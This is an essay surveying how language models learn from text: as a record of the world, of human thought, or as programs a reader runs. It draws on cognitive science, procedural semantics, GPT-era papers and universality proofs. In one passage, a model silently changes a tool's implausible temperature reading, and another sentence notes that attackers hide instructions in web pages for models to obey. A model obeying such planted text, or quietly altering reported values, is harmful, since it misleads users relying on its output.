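If text is a record of the world, a false sentence is an error that enough true sentences will outweigh. The same sentence is good evidence about its author if text is a record of human thought, and a model that always predicted true statements would do badly on text by people who believe false ones. The model still needs knowledge of the world to predict what other authors write. For example, it needs to know the physics of glass to predict what a materials scientist would write about a window.

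Andreas thought that language models at the time did this only sometimes. One of his examples of an odd prediction is "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", which is grammatical, but it is hard to imagine why anyone would say it. He contrasted these models with children, who can see what a speaker is looking at and doing, and use this to connect words with what the speaker has in mind. Language models have improved a great deal since 2022, so the grilled cheese example is weak evidence about current ones.

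Learning to think as people do goes further than working out what someone believes. The roboticist Sergey Levine made this larger claim about language models in his essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave*. The prisoners in Plato's cave see only shadows of real things. A reader's notes, *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, summarize the essay as saying that a language model reconstructs the human mind from the shadow it casts on the internet. Because people produce most text, while cameras produce video, a model trained on text can copy human mental representations without having to develop its own from raw observation.

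If a language model gets its abilities by copying what minds produce, as Levine claims, it would resemble a mind even if it learned in a completely different way from a brain. This weakens the case for inferring how the brain works from an algorithm that reproduces what the mind does. A passage from the essay that latentnumber (2025) quoted in a comment on *Language Models in Plato's Cave* supports that inference by comparing theories of the mind with Hooke's law, which physicists accept as the right account of a spring because it is simple and predicts well. By the same standard, a simple algorithm that reproduced the mind's main functions would probably be the one the brain uses.

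A model can also learn to copy what people write without learning how they think. One person works out 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 and another as 480 − 72, and both write down 408. If they write only the answer, no amount of such text can show which method either of them used, and a model might learn a third. Text that includes the working narrows down the possibilities, and textbooks, proofs and arguments contain plenty of it. Text may contain little to copy for skills that people have but cannot describe, such as recognising a face.

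### A probabilistic language of thought

Fodor's mentalese is best suited to deduction, in which a conclusion either follows or doesn't, but most everyday thinking is about what is likely. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) suggest that the inner language is a probabilistic programming language, which is used to write programs that make random choices. A thinker's background knowledge is a program that generates possible situations. A statement becomes a *condition*, which rules out the situations that don't fit it, and a question becomes a *query* about the situations that remain.

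In one of their examples the program generates tabletop scenes. It chooses how many objects there are, makes each one a mug, a can or a bowl, and colours it red, blue, green or yellow, with equal chances for each shape and colour. The sentence "There's a blue thing" then becomes

```
(condition (> (length ((filter-color blue)
                       (objects-in-scene 'this-scene))) 0))
```

Read from the inside out, this expression takes the objects in the scene, keeps the blue ones, counts them, and requires the count to be greater than zero. The question "Is there a mug?" becomes a query with the same structure. To answer it, the computer generates many random scenes, discards those with nothing blue, and reports how many of the rest contain a mug.

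With this method, a sentence can change the probability of things it doesn't mention. For simplicity, suppose that the table holds either one object or two, with equal probability. The chance of a mug is then 1/3 with one object and 5/9 with two, or 44% overall. A scene with two objects is more likely to contain something blue (7/16 against 1/4), so hearing that there is a blue thing raises the probability of two objects from 1/2 to 7/11. This raises the chance of a mug to 47%.

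Wong and colleagues also describe a tug-of-war tournament. Each player has a strength, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and a laziness that affects how often the player slacks off. Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on computer code, writes code for a program that simulates the tournament, based on an account of matches in which Josh beats Lio, then Alex, then both of them together. From a thousand simulations that fit these results, the program estimates that Josh's strength is a little less than one standard deviation above average and that Gabe, a newcomer, has a 23.9% chance of beating him. A win by Gabe would lead the program to rate him as strong if Josh rarely slacks off, but would raise his rating much less if Josh often does.

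Codex added reasonable thresholds that nobody had stated, translating "pretty strong" as a strength above 60 and "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9. It also dropped the suggestion in "even working as a team" that Lio and Alex had coordinated well. Earlier studies found that the predictions of a program like this closely match the ones people make about tug-of-war. This is good evidence about how people weigh such results, but it doesn't show that their brains contain anything like the program. Wong and colleagues present the examples as illustrations, and each starts with a background program already in place.

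If Wong and colleagues are right about people, text leaves out most of the machinery of thought. "There's a blue thing" takes one statement of code, but the program that gives the statement its meaning runs to about fifty lines, and the speaker assumes that the listener already has it. A model trained on text would have to work out such programs from a very large number of statements like this one. The language model in their main examples doesn't have to do this, because it only translates and the program does the inference.

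### Thinking without words

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue that language transmits knowledge but is not what makes complex thought possible. In a passage Rothschild quotes, they write that it "only reflects, rather than gives rise to" the sophistication of human cognition.

Part of their case comes from brain imaging findings, which Lupyan and colleagues summarise while disagreeing with the conclusion. Hearing or reading sentences activates a network in the frontal and temporal lobes. Wordless tasks that involve numbers, understanding actions or working out what other people believe do not. If people did those tasks in English, the network should be active.

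Other evidence comes from aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, usually after a stroke. If people needed language to think, losing it should also destroy their ability to think. Lupyan and colleagues acknowledge that people with aphasia show no pronounced difficulty in working out what others believe. An adult who has lost much of their language can still understand that someone else is mistaken, which is hard to explain if that kind of thinking takes place in sentences.

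These findings count heavily against Dennett's version of the thought account but much less against Fodor's, since Fodor also held that thought comes first. But they add to the problem of missing reasoning, because people who write to communicate include what their readers need and leave out much of how they reached their conclusions. Text may therefore preserve people's conclusions better than their reasoning.

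Lupyan and colleagues reply that a separate brain network for language doesn't show that the rest of the mind works independently of language. Skills such as parsing grammar may become specialised with practice, while the concepts people learned through language continue to shape the rest of their thinking. This could also explain why adults with aphasia can still reason about other people's beliefs. Children learn what others are thinking largely because others tell them, and deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language struggle with tasks that test this reasoning. Adults with aphasia have had decades of conversation, so they may have kept an ability they needed language to develop.

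They also cite tasks that don't appear to involve words but on which people with aphasia do worse, such as solving nonverbal reasoning puzzles and noticing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. A stroke can also damage neighbouring brain regions, so these cases don't prove that the loss of language is responsible. Experiments on healthy people are better evidence because researchers can change the language and hold the rest of the experience constant. People learn a category more easily if it has a name, and they learn rules less well if the experimenter interferes with their use of language. Lupyan and colleagues conclude that language helps people build and use concepts, not that people think in words.

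Rothschild replies with the example of language models, which start with random weights and no mentalese and learn to reason from text. He takes this as proof that a system can learn to reason in natural language without first having a language of thought, a possibility that Fodor dismissed.

This is a good answer to Fodor's argument about learning, at least as a claim about every possible learner. It doesn't show that a trained model has no mentalese, because training might have produced it. It also doesn't show how children learn, since they start with far more innate structure and encounter far less language, as Rothschild accepts. For people, he relies on other evidence, including the doubts of developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey, who argue against an innate inner language as expressive as English. He notes that we still don't know whether people would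 have a concept like "or" without language.

Rothschild can also accept Fedorenko and colleagues' claim that no tested form of thought requires language. In his view, language makes some inferences much easier, for reasons related to compression, and people or animals may manage simpler versions without it. He adds that language models don't show whether the benefit comes from the language itself or from what people have written in it, because a model learns both at once. If the benefit comes mostly from the content, the models' success is little evidence on whether natural language is a medium of thought.

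Lupyan and colleagues think that a model trained on text learns "the world through human eyes". This phrase fits both the view that text encodes the world and the view that it encodes human thought. Among other things, the model learns concepts, such as exact numbers, that people worked out over generations and that few individuals would have invented alone. On this view, text mainly records how a community has come to think, and any one author's thoughts are a small part of that record.

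### Thinking before language

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, one of Wong's co-authors, argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), an essay in *Daedalus*, that intelligence begins with the ability to model a changing world and choose actions in it. Infants have this ability before they can talk, and mice have it with no language at all and brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. In people, language grows out of this ability, and Tenenbaum thinks AI developers have that order backwards. Language then greatly extends the ability by letting people learn from others and combine old ideas in new ways.

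He sees the uneven abilities of language models as a symptom of the wrong order. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, but got less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. A person who could do the first would find the second trivial. But this is evidence about one model at one time. If a later model did well on both, the evidence would no longer hold, and we still wouldn't know whether thinking has to come first.

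The experiments he describes test the alternative more directly. In one, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model translated the same descriptions into simulation programs. The programs' results, averaged over several translations and simulations, predicted people's answers almost as well as an earlier simulation model had predicted people's judgments of pictures.

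In that experiment, as in most models of this kind, researchers had written at least part of the background program, and nobody does that for a child. Tenenbaum's colleagues have therefore built a *model synthesis architecture*, which writes a small new program for each problem. One test concerned canoe races:

1. A language model translates the results and the question into code, so that "Val and Gale lost to Sam and Kay" becomes a condition.
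2. It then describes in ordinary English what might matter, for example that stronger athletes probably tend to put in more effort.
3. It turns these descriptions into a probabilistic program, which computes the answer.

The researchers also asked people to think of new factors that might affect a race, such as a competitor who had a stomach virus or had barely slept. When these factors were included, the system's judgements were much closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning only in English. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary, and agreement with people on sports problems is a narrow test.

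Text also plays a larger role in the prototype than the essay's title suggests. In the block experiment, the language model only translated, but in the prototype it also has to supply background knowledge, including that sick paddlers are weaker, which it learned from text and code that people wrote. If the result holds for other kinds of problems, it would suggest that text is a good source of people's beliefs about what causes what, and that models need more help reasoning consistently from those beliefs.

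## Text as a program that its reader runs

In Wong and colleagues' examples, a language model translates "There's a blue thing" into a line of code, and a separate program runs it. On the view that text is itself a program, readers run the sentence themselves, so no separate program is needed. Linguists and computer scientists made this claim about human hearers almost fifty years before anyone made it about large language models.

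### Compiling a sentence

Davies and Isard gave the idea its slogan in "Utterances as Programs", a chapter of *Machine Intelligence 7* (1972). The chapter belongs to procedural semantics, an approach to meaning that compares a hearer to a computer. The computer first compiles a program, translating it into instructions the machine can execute, and then runs it. Someone who hears "Give me your wallet" compiles the request by understanding it, and can then decide whether to run it by handing over the wallet. A question compiles into instructions to search for an answer, and a statement compiles into instructions to change the hearer's beliefs, which a suspicious hearer may also refuse to run.

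Most text consists of statements, so the account needs them to count as programs too. The linguist Peter Harder, in *Meaning as Input* (2009), shows how they could. In "The UN condemned the test", he treats "the test" as an instruction to find a suitable test for the sentence to be about. Grammar then gives the order of the operations. He analyses "The test happened" as

declarative (past tense (HAPPEN (definite (TEST))))

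This expression runs from the innermost brackets outwards. It takes the idea of a test, picks out a particular test, represents it as happening, places that event in the past, and presents the result as a claim.

Around 1970, Terry Winograd had built a working system on similar lines called SHRDLU, which turned typed English sentences into procedures for moving simulated blocks. By 1986 he had come to doubt that the words alone could determine the procedure. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, he and Fernando Flores imagined someone who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, but the water is in the cells of an eggplant. The answer is true but doesn't help someone who is thirsty. On their view, what an utterance does depends on the purposes and background that speaker and hearer share, so the same sentence can be a different program for a different hearer.

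Critics of procedural semantics also pointed out that a program is a string of symbols too. Compiling "the glass is full" into machine code changes the notation but doesn't explain what connects either version to a glass. Yorick Wilks, reviewing the arguments of Fodor and others, called the debate over whether programs can embody meaning "chronic". The objection is serious for a theory of meaning, but it matters less for the program account of language models. That account requires only that sentences specify what a reader should do next, so it doesn't have to explain how words connect to things.

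### Programming people

In *How Language Programs the Mind* (2015), the psychologist Gary Lupyan and the cognitive scientist Benjamin Bergen turn the comparison into a testable claim about human minds. They begin with a school in Thailand that trains macaques to gather coconuts. A trainer coaxes each monkey to touch a coconut, then to start spinning it, and rewards every small step. The elementary course takes three to six months. A person will never climb as well, but understands the goal within seconds of hearing it. Lupyan and Bergen conclude that animals are trainable, whereas people from about the age of two are also programmable.

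Their most striking evidence is a simple task in which adults press one button if two pictures are the same and another if they differ. Adults who are told the rule find the task trivial, but many who have to discover it by trial and error never do. This shows how much trial and error a short instruction can save, though it doesn't show that people need the words "same" and "different" to have the concepts.

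A better-controlled experiment compared words with other sounds. People recognised a picture of a dog faster after hearing "dog" than after hearing a bark. Familiarity could explain that result, so the researchers invented "alien musical instruments" and taught people either their names or their sounds. People still recognised the instruments faster after hearing the names. Lupyan and Bergen think this is because a bark comes from a particular dog, while the word brings to mind what dogs have in common. People also seem to use words to program themselves, as well as one another. Lupyan and Bergen cite experiments in which people find objects faster if they say the name aloud, and switch between tasks less easily when something interferes with their inner speech.

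A single word that calls something to mind is more like a button than a program, because a program has parts that combine, and their arrangement affects the result. Some of the experiments do show sentences working like programs in this sense. Reading that Mark's bananas looked ready to eat brings yellow to mind, but the effect disappears when the sentence says they were not ready to eat. People also respond measurably differently to "You handed Andy the pizza" and "Andy handed you the pizza", although both contain the same words.

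Lupyan and Bergen, who reject mentalese, argue that words act directly on the representations that people use to see and move. For example, if a friend is looking for Bill in a crowd, hearing "He is wearing a red hat" adjusts the friend's visual search. If that is right, people have much of the machinery that language controls before they learn to talk. A child who hears "spin the coconut" has hands and has seen things spin, whereas a language model has to acquire the machinery and the language together.

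Some of this can be learned from language alone. People blind from birth know that purple is more like blue than like green, and their judgements of colour similarity are very close to those of sighted people. But they can also connect words to their other senses and a lifetime of experience, so they are only a partial model of a learner that has only text.

### A language with no manual

The program account treats text as an *unsupervised programming language*. A programming language normally comes with an interpreter, the software that carries out its instructions, and a manual that defines each command. In supervised learning, the learner gets inputs paired with the correct outputs. Ordinary text comes with neither a manual nor such pairs, so the learner has to infer the interpreter from the instructions, descriptions of procedures and some of the results, which are mixed in with everything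 else that people write.

Suppose a learner finds the line "reverse the list: a, b, c" in its training text, followed by "c, b, a". It could explain the result in several ways.

| What "reverse" might mean | a, b, c becomes | b, d, a, c becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Put the items in the opposite order | c, b, a | c, a, d, b |
| Sort the items from Z to A | c, b, a | d, c, b, a |
| Swap the first item and the last | c, b, a | c, d, a, b |

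The first example fits all three interpretations equally well, so repeating it would not distinguish them. One example with the second list would be enough to distinguish these three. Text without worked examples can also help. A manual for office software might mention reversing a list so that the newest entry comes first, and a programming tutorial might say that reversing a list twice restores its original order. Sorting from Z to A does not have this property, because doing it twice leaves the list sorted.

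Next-token prediction rewards getting this right. If a model predicts only that the answer repeats the three items, it spreads its probability evenly over six possible orders, and its loss on the order is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A model with the right interpreter has almost no loss on the order. With ten different items there are about 3.6 million orders, and the interpreter reduces the loss by 21.8 bits. But if such a passage turns up once in ten million tokens, the reduction averages only about two millionths of a bit per token. An interpreter could therefore be very useful while barely affecting the average loss.

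Predicting text is also different from following the instructions in it. In an exercise book, the line "reverse the list: a, b, c" is usually followed by the next exercise, with the answers at the back. A model that predicts such books well will sometimes respond to an instruction by writing another instruction. It can learn from text how to carry out an instruction and when a writer is likely to do so.

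### From task descriptions to prompts

The view entered machine learning with the paper that introduced GPT-2, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), by Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI. A system that does one task, they wrote, has to estimate p(output | input). A system that does many tasks has to know which one is wanted, so it has to estimate

p(output | input, task).

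Earlier systems often had a separate component for each task. Radford and colleagues observed that language can specify the task, the input and the output in a single sequence of symbols. A translation example can be written as "translate to French", then the English text, then the French text. People already write such sequences, as when a journalist quotes a French remark and adds what it means in English. They speculated that a large enough language model would learn to perform these tasks because doing so would help it predict the text.

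The evidence was modest. To get GPT-2 to summarize a news article, the researchers added "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") to the end, because people online often write it before a summary. On the usual measure, overlap with a human summary, the results were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. But they got clearly worse without the "TL;DR:", so the model was responding to it as an instruction. GPT-2 could also translate French into English, though badly. Its training data contained only about ten megabytes of French, which had slipped through when the researchers tried to remove foreign-language pages.

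GPT-3, a much larger model, followed in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown and colleagues put a few solved examples in the prompt, the text the model is given to continue. This is few-shot prompting, a form of in-context learning, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly about 77% of the time with no examples and every time with several. With five-digit numbers, it was right about one time in ten even with examples.

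A person who has learned to add in columns takes longer over bigger numbers but uses the same method. GPT-3 often failed on bigger numbers, so it had evidently not learned that procedure in a form it could run at any length. It also almost never managed to spell a word backwards, partly because a model that receives a word as one or two tokens doesn't receive the individual letters. Brown and colleagues raised the possibility that examples merely help the model to recognise a task it already learned in training.

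By 2026 prompting has become the ordinary way to use a language model, and users rarely need to supply solved examples. They describe what they want, often at length, and attach the relevant documents. Developers write standing instructions that apply to every conversation, and they let models call other software and carry out many steps from a single request. This appears to support the program account, but it is weaker evidence about pretraining than GPT-3's simple arithmetic. After pretraining, developers now train models further on instructions paired with good responses and reward them for completing tasks. Current models therefore follow instructions partly because of supervision that GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not have.

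### The model as a processor

If prompts are programs, a language model might be the machine that runs them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made this comparison in 2023, when programmers were starting to build systems that call a language model many times for one task. The model corresponds to the processor, and its context, the text it can process at once, corresponds to working memory. A searchable store of documents corresponds to the disk, and the ordinary code that decides what to send to the model next is the program. GPT-4 at the time could handle about 8,000 tokens, or very roughly 32 kilobytes of English, which is half the memory of the Commodore 64, a 1982 home computer.

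The comparison helps explain how people build these systems. When a task needs more text than the context can hold, software fetches the relevant passages and drops others. Meijer's *Virtual Machinations* compares this to virtual memory, in which a computer moves data between disk and working memory as a program needs it. A prompt also stores instructions and data in the same form, as a conventional computer does. The instruction "Summarise these documents" and the documents themselves are both text. A model can therefore treat a sentence in a document as a command, and attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in web pages.

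Language models differ from processors in how they handle the contents of memory. A processor can fetch any item from its working memory equally well, whereas Meijer notes that models seem to attend more to the beginning and end of their context. Models may also alter what they fetch. In one of his examples, a weather service returns a temperature of 10,000°F for Palo Alto, and the model silently reports 100°F because that is more plausible. Nobody could build reliable software on a processor that made such corrections, even sensible ones. Meijer's solution is to give the model only a name for the value, so that it can pass the temperature along without seeing it.

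The operations are also much less well defined. Adding two numbers has one right answer, but a report has many acceptable summaries, and Millidge points out that a model may give different ones even when its settings are chosen to remove randomness. Small error rates matter in long programs. If each step independently works 99% of the time, a sequence of a hundred steps works only about 37% of the time. Processors execute billions of steps a second, and programmers rarely have to think about one failing.

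The model also doesn't always have a program to follow. Meijer compares it to a branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which instruction will come next so that the chip can start on it early. A branch predictor guesses at instructions in a program already written, while a language model generates the program one step at a time as it runs. This may be the model's great advantage over a conventional processor, since a user can ask for something no programmer foresaw. It also means the user's request is often closer to a specification than to a program.

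### What the universality proofs show

Several researchers have proved that a language model can be a general-purpose computer in the mathematical sense. The standard is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape contains a description of that machine, so it can compute anything that any computer can. A system is computationally universal, or Turing-complete, if it can do the same.

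Dale Schuurmans gave the first of these proofs for a real, trained model in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023). He connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM to an external memory and had it imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. At each step:

1. Simple software fetches a prompt from the memory and fills in the current values.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces a short response.
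3. The software stores the response and uses it to choose the next prompt.

A machine with 15 states and two symbols needs at most 30 rules, so Schuurmans could check that the model handled each one correctly. He didn't change the model's weights. But the external memory has to be unlimited, and the model contributes only a table of 30 entries.

In 2024 Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini removed the external memory. They used a Lag system, a very simple kind of computer that repeatedly looks at the start of a string, deletes the first symbol and adds something to the end. For example, if the rule for "ab" is to add "c", the string "abd" becomes "bdc". They proved that a Lag system with 2,027 rules is universal, and found a single prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. The model's own output serves as the tape. The result requires that this output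 can grow without limit as the model's window moves along it, and that the model always chooses its most probable token. Real systems have finite storage, and some give varying answers even when asked for the most probable token.

Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (2024) that a single transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. The transformer has a fixed size, and they constructed its weights by hand. It can write any number of intermediate steps, and the precision with which it stores numbers must grow slowly, with the logarithm of the computation's length. The prompts are coded descriptions of machines, and the proof doesn't require the network to have seen any English.

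These proofs show that prompts can be programs in the full sense, which was not obvious, but they offer little support for the claim that text teaches a model to run programs. Even very simple systems can be universal, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off by a handful of rules. Qiu and colleagues' transformer is universal without having learned anything, and Schuurmans's model needed only to follow a short list of explicit rules. Neither result shows how often a model will carry out an ordinary English instruction as its author intended.

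### An unreliable language

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, wrote in 2023 that English was the hottest new programming language. Marcus, in *The hottest new programming language is English! Or maybe not*, replied that it was an unreliable one. In his experience, computers had always done exactly what he told them, so any bug was his own mistake and he could fix it. With a language model, a correct instruction may have no effect. As an example, he cited hidden English instructions that OpenAI had reportedly given to GPT-4 and that the system's output plainly violated. The text of those instructions came from internet rumour, and models have become far more dependable since he wrote.

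His other point doesn't depend on how good the models are. Programmers use formal languages because these make it easier to specify what they want, as the entrepreneur Phil Libin told him. English leaves a lot unspecified. "Reverse the list: top, pan, tub" could mean "tub, pan, top" or, if the writer is compiling word puzzles, "pot, nap, but". Even a better reader can't find information in a sentence that its writer left out, so a reader who gets the right answer has to get that information from somewhere else.

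People also have trouble with the ambiguity of English. One reader responded to Marcus that "you just don't understand what I'm saying" is a bug report between two English speakers. If so, ambiguity is a good reason not to write banking software in English, but it doesn't refute the program account, since people manage to instruct one another in English all the time. They do it by working out what the speaker probably wants and what the situation allows, which the host with the eggplant failed to do. An interpreter for English therefore needs to know a good deal about the world and about other people, so the program account depends partly on the other two accounts, that text encodes the world and that it encodes human thought.

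A deeper objection is that being able to program a model with text doesn't show that text taught it programs. A model that had learned only facts and the habits of people who write would still answer "Name the capital of France" correctly, because it would know the capital and would have read many exchanges in which people answer questions. The instruction would select something the model already knew, much as a catalogue number selects a library book.

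How serious this objection is depends on which version of the program account is meant. In the broad version, every sentence is a program because every sentence changes the reader's state. This is hard to deny but explains very little, since the sight of a falling glass also changes a witness's state. In the narrow version, models learn operations that they can apply to new material, and they learn them largely from passages that state or display a procedure. This could turn out to be false. If it is true, a model that can reverse a list of familiar words should also be able to reverse a list of invented ones, even at lengths it has rarely met in training. Removing recipes, worked exercises and computer code from the training text should also damage a model's ability to follow new instructions much more than removing the same amount of description would.

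## What each account implies for training on text

On the world account, removing recipes and worked exercises from the training text should do less harm than removing descriptions. On the thought account, the harm should depend on how much reasoning the removed passages showed.

### One ball, four boxes

A ball is in one of four boxes, each equally likely, so specifying its position takes 2 bits. A witness looks and writes down a box number. She names the right box with probability 3/4 and each wrong box with probability 1/12. Once a reader has seen her report, the remaining uncertainty about the ball is

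(3/4) × log₂(4/3) + 3 × (1/12) × log₂ 12 = 0.31 + 0.90 = 1.21 bits,

so the report carries 2 − 1.21 = 0.79 bits.

Now a second witness, who looked independently, names the same box. The chance that both name the right box is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. The chance that both name the same wrong one is 3 × 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/48. Given that they agree, the probability that they are right is

(9/16) / (9/16 + 1/48) = 27/28, or about 0.96.

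The two witnesses disagree five times in twelve, and then each of the two boxes they named has a probability of only 45%. Averaged over agreement and disagreement, a reader who has to guess after two reports is right 75% of the time, the same as after one, but the reader now knows when to trust the guess. A third witness makes the guess itself more accurate. If the reader chooses the box with the most votes and settles ties at random, the guess is right seven times in eight.

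A language model has access only to the reports, not to the boxes, and its loss depends only on how well it predicts the reports. Without an earlier report, its loss on a box number is 2 bits. If it treats the second report as being about the same ball as the first, it assigns a probability of 7/12 to the same number appearing again, and its average loss falls to 1.64 bits. As the number of reports grows, the loss approaches 1.21 bits. Learning more about the ball can't reduce the loss below that, because even someone who knew exactly where the ball was couldn't predict the witnesses' mistakes.

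On the world account, a learner acquires the ball's position from such reports, and that position explains 0.79 of the 2 bits in each one.

The thought account is concerned with the other 1.21 bits, which may be random or may follow a pattern. If one witness counts the boxes from the wrong end, a learner that discovers this can predict her errors. Her beliefs can also help it predict text when the ball's position doesn't. If somebody moves the ball while she is out of the room, she will probably look in the old box in a story about her.

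Suppose the text continues "it was moved two boxes on", and the boxes stand in a circle. On the program account, the learner acquires an operation that turns 2 into 4 and 3 into 1. If a reader had given box 2 a probability of 3/4, the operation moves that probability to box 4. The sentence gives no new evidence about where the ball started. The same operation also works in a circle of seven boxes, where it turns 6 into 1, and for dinner guests who each move two seats on.

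### Can a model know more than its authors?

A model trained to imitate people seems unable to do better than the best of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this. Suppose that several experts answer the same questions equally often, and that a model learns the exact mixture of their answers. If the model then picks answers at random in the same proportions, its average score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. For example, if the answer is "box 2" in three quarters of the reports about where a ball is, this model will output "box 2" three quarters of the time.

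The proof fails if the model stops copying the proportions. Lowering a language model's temperature setting makes likely answers more likely. At temperature T, the usual method raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1/2 it squares them, so 3/4 and 1/12 become 9/16 and 1/144, and after rescaling the right box has a probability of 27/28. This is the same calculation as for two witnesses who agree. As T approaches zero, the probability that the model gives the most common answer among its sources approaches 1.

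Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained a model on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and at a temperature near zero it played at about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players, and the researchers attributed this to a lack of diversity in its training games.

The right answer doesn't need a majority. If witnesses name the right box 40% of the time and each of three wrong boxes 20%, the right box still wins the vote. Krestnikov (2026) points out in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that split errors like these can make a model seem to favor the truth more than it does. He trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. To correct for split errors, he compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined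 probability of all possible wrong ones. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59%, and smaller ones did not favor correct solutions.

When the errors all followed one false rule, the same model scored about 49%. Voting can't correct errors that witnesses share. If they all see the boxes in a mirror and take box 1 for box 4, a model can predict a million reports perfectly and still be wrong about the ball. Krestnikov did find one consistent false rule that lost out to the correct one, which he can't fully explain, so consistency alone may not always protect an error.

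Shared errors do less damage if the people who know better also write more. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, drop the assumption that every expert answers every question equally often. They prove that for a model to beat both of two experts, a and b, by copying their mixture, the following average over questions has to be positive:

(a's score − b's score) × (a's share of the text − b's share of the text).

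A lawyer might be right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of questions on cryptography, and a cryptographer might have the opposite record. Each is then right 70% of the time overall. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the average above is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A model that copies this mixture is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time, which makes it more accurate than either person without changing the temperature.

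A model could also combine facts that different authors knew separately. Suppose one witness writes that the ball is in Anna's box, and another, who never saw the ball, writes that Anna's box is the third. Someone who reads both can work out that the ball is in the third box, which neither witness knew. When Abreu and colleagues trained a model on invented facts of this kind, it correctly answered 34% of the questions that required facts from two different experts, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. It correctly answered more than 60% when it wrote down the linking fact first.

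None of this helps with facts that left no trace in the text, such as the colour of a ball that nobody described. So a model can have more information about the world than any one author of its training text, but by the data processing inequality it cannot get more from that text than all the authors had between them.

That limit applies to information, so a model could still reach new conclusions within it. The answer to a long multiplication follows from the two numbers, so it adds no information in the mathematical sense, even if nobody has ever worked it out. If the program account is right and models learn operations, they could reach many conclusions that no author of their training text reached. Models that learn only what people concluded will have trouble going further, however many authors' work they train on.

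### Predicting text as well as a person

A common argument for training on text is that writing draws on logic, common sense and knowledge of cause and effect. A model that predicted text as well as people do would therefore have to be about as good as people at all of these.

A model could match people's average loss and still be far worse at reasoning, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose nine tokens in ten are routine and the tenth takes some reasoning to predict. If people's loss were 2 bits on a routine token and 3 on one that takes reasoning, their average would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 bits. A model that had memorised an enormous number of quotations and stock phrases might have a loss of only 1.8 bits on the routine tokens and 4.8 on the others, which also averages 2.1.

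The argument is stronger for particular passages. If a model predicts the solutions of new detective stories as well as a good reader does, it must do something that works as well as the reader's inference. The argument is also stronger near the lowest loss any predictor could reach, because by then the model has learned the easy patterns and can improve only by learning whatever else is predictable. But the argument doesn't favour any of the three accounts, because solving a detective story takes knowledge of poisons, an understanding of motives and the ability to follow a chain of steps.

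In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, goes further. He thinks predicting text can require more intelligence than even the cleverest author has, because predicting a text can take much more skill than writing it. His example is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers before the primes themselves. Someone can write "3,233, 53, 61" by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but to predict the last two numbers from the first, a model has to factorise 3,233. Factorising is harder than multiplying, and for numbers hundreds of digits long nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer.

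Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do. A witness only has to report what she saw, while a model has to predict the reports of thousands of witnesses with different eyesight and habits. His conclusion is a problem for the thought account, at least for the version in which a model's reasoning should resemble a person's.

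A reply quoted alongside the essay calls the comparison plainly wrong, because human brains also try to predict what the senses will deliver next, and doing that perfectly would be about as hard as predicting text perfectly. The reply is right that a perfect predictor should not be compared with an ordinary person, since an actual model with a good score may have learned far less than a perfect score would require. But there is still a difference between being one writer and predicting all writers, so the reply weakens Yudkowsky's claim about difficulty more than his doubt about human-like thinking.

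### Jang's proposal

Suppose a model has learned to follow "it was moved two boxes on" for any number of boxes. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, thinks this kind of ability is the main thing that language has to teach. Jang (2021), in *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization*, proposes that the structure of language is the structure of generalisation, the ability to handle cases that were not in the training data. He takes five kinds of generalisation from work on language by Hupkes and colleagues, and borrows examples of the same five in a robot that stacks blocks:

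- *Systematicity* is combining familiar parts in a new way. A learner that knows "Bob ate pizza" and "Alice ran home" can understand "Bob ran home", and the robot can build an arrangement it has not built before.
- *Productivity* is going beyond the lengths met in training, with a longer book or a taller stack.
- *Substitutivity* is treating equivalent things alike. "Had Domino's at noon" means nearly the same as "ate pizza for lunch", and a block's colour makes no difference to how it stacks.
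- *Localism* is ignoring distant context. The sum 2 + 3 is 5 whatever comes after it, and an object across the room doesn't affect the stack.
- *Overgeneralisation*, in this list, means handling exceptions to a rule. The past tense of "break" is "broke", and the robot should not stack a cylinder as it would a cube.

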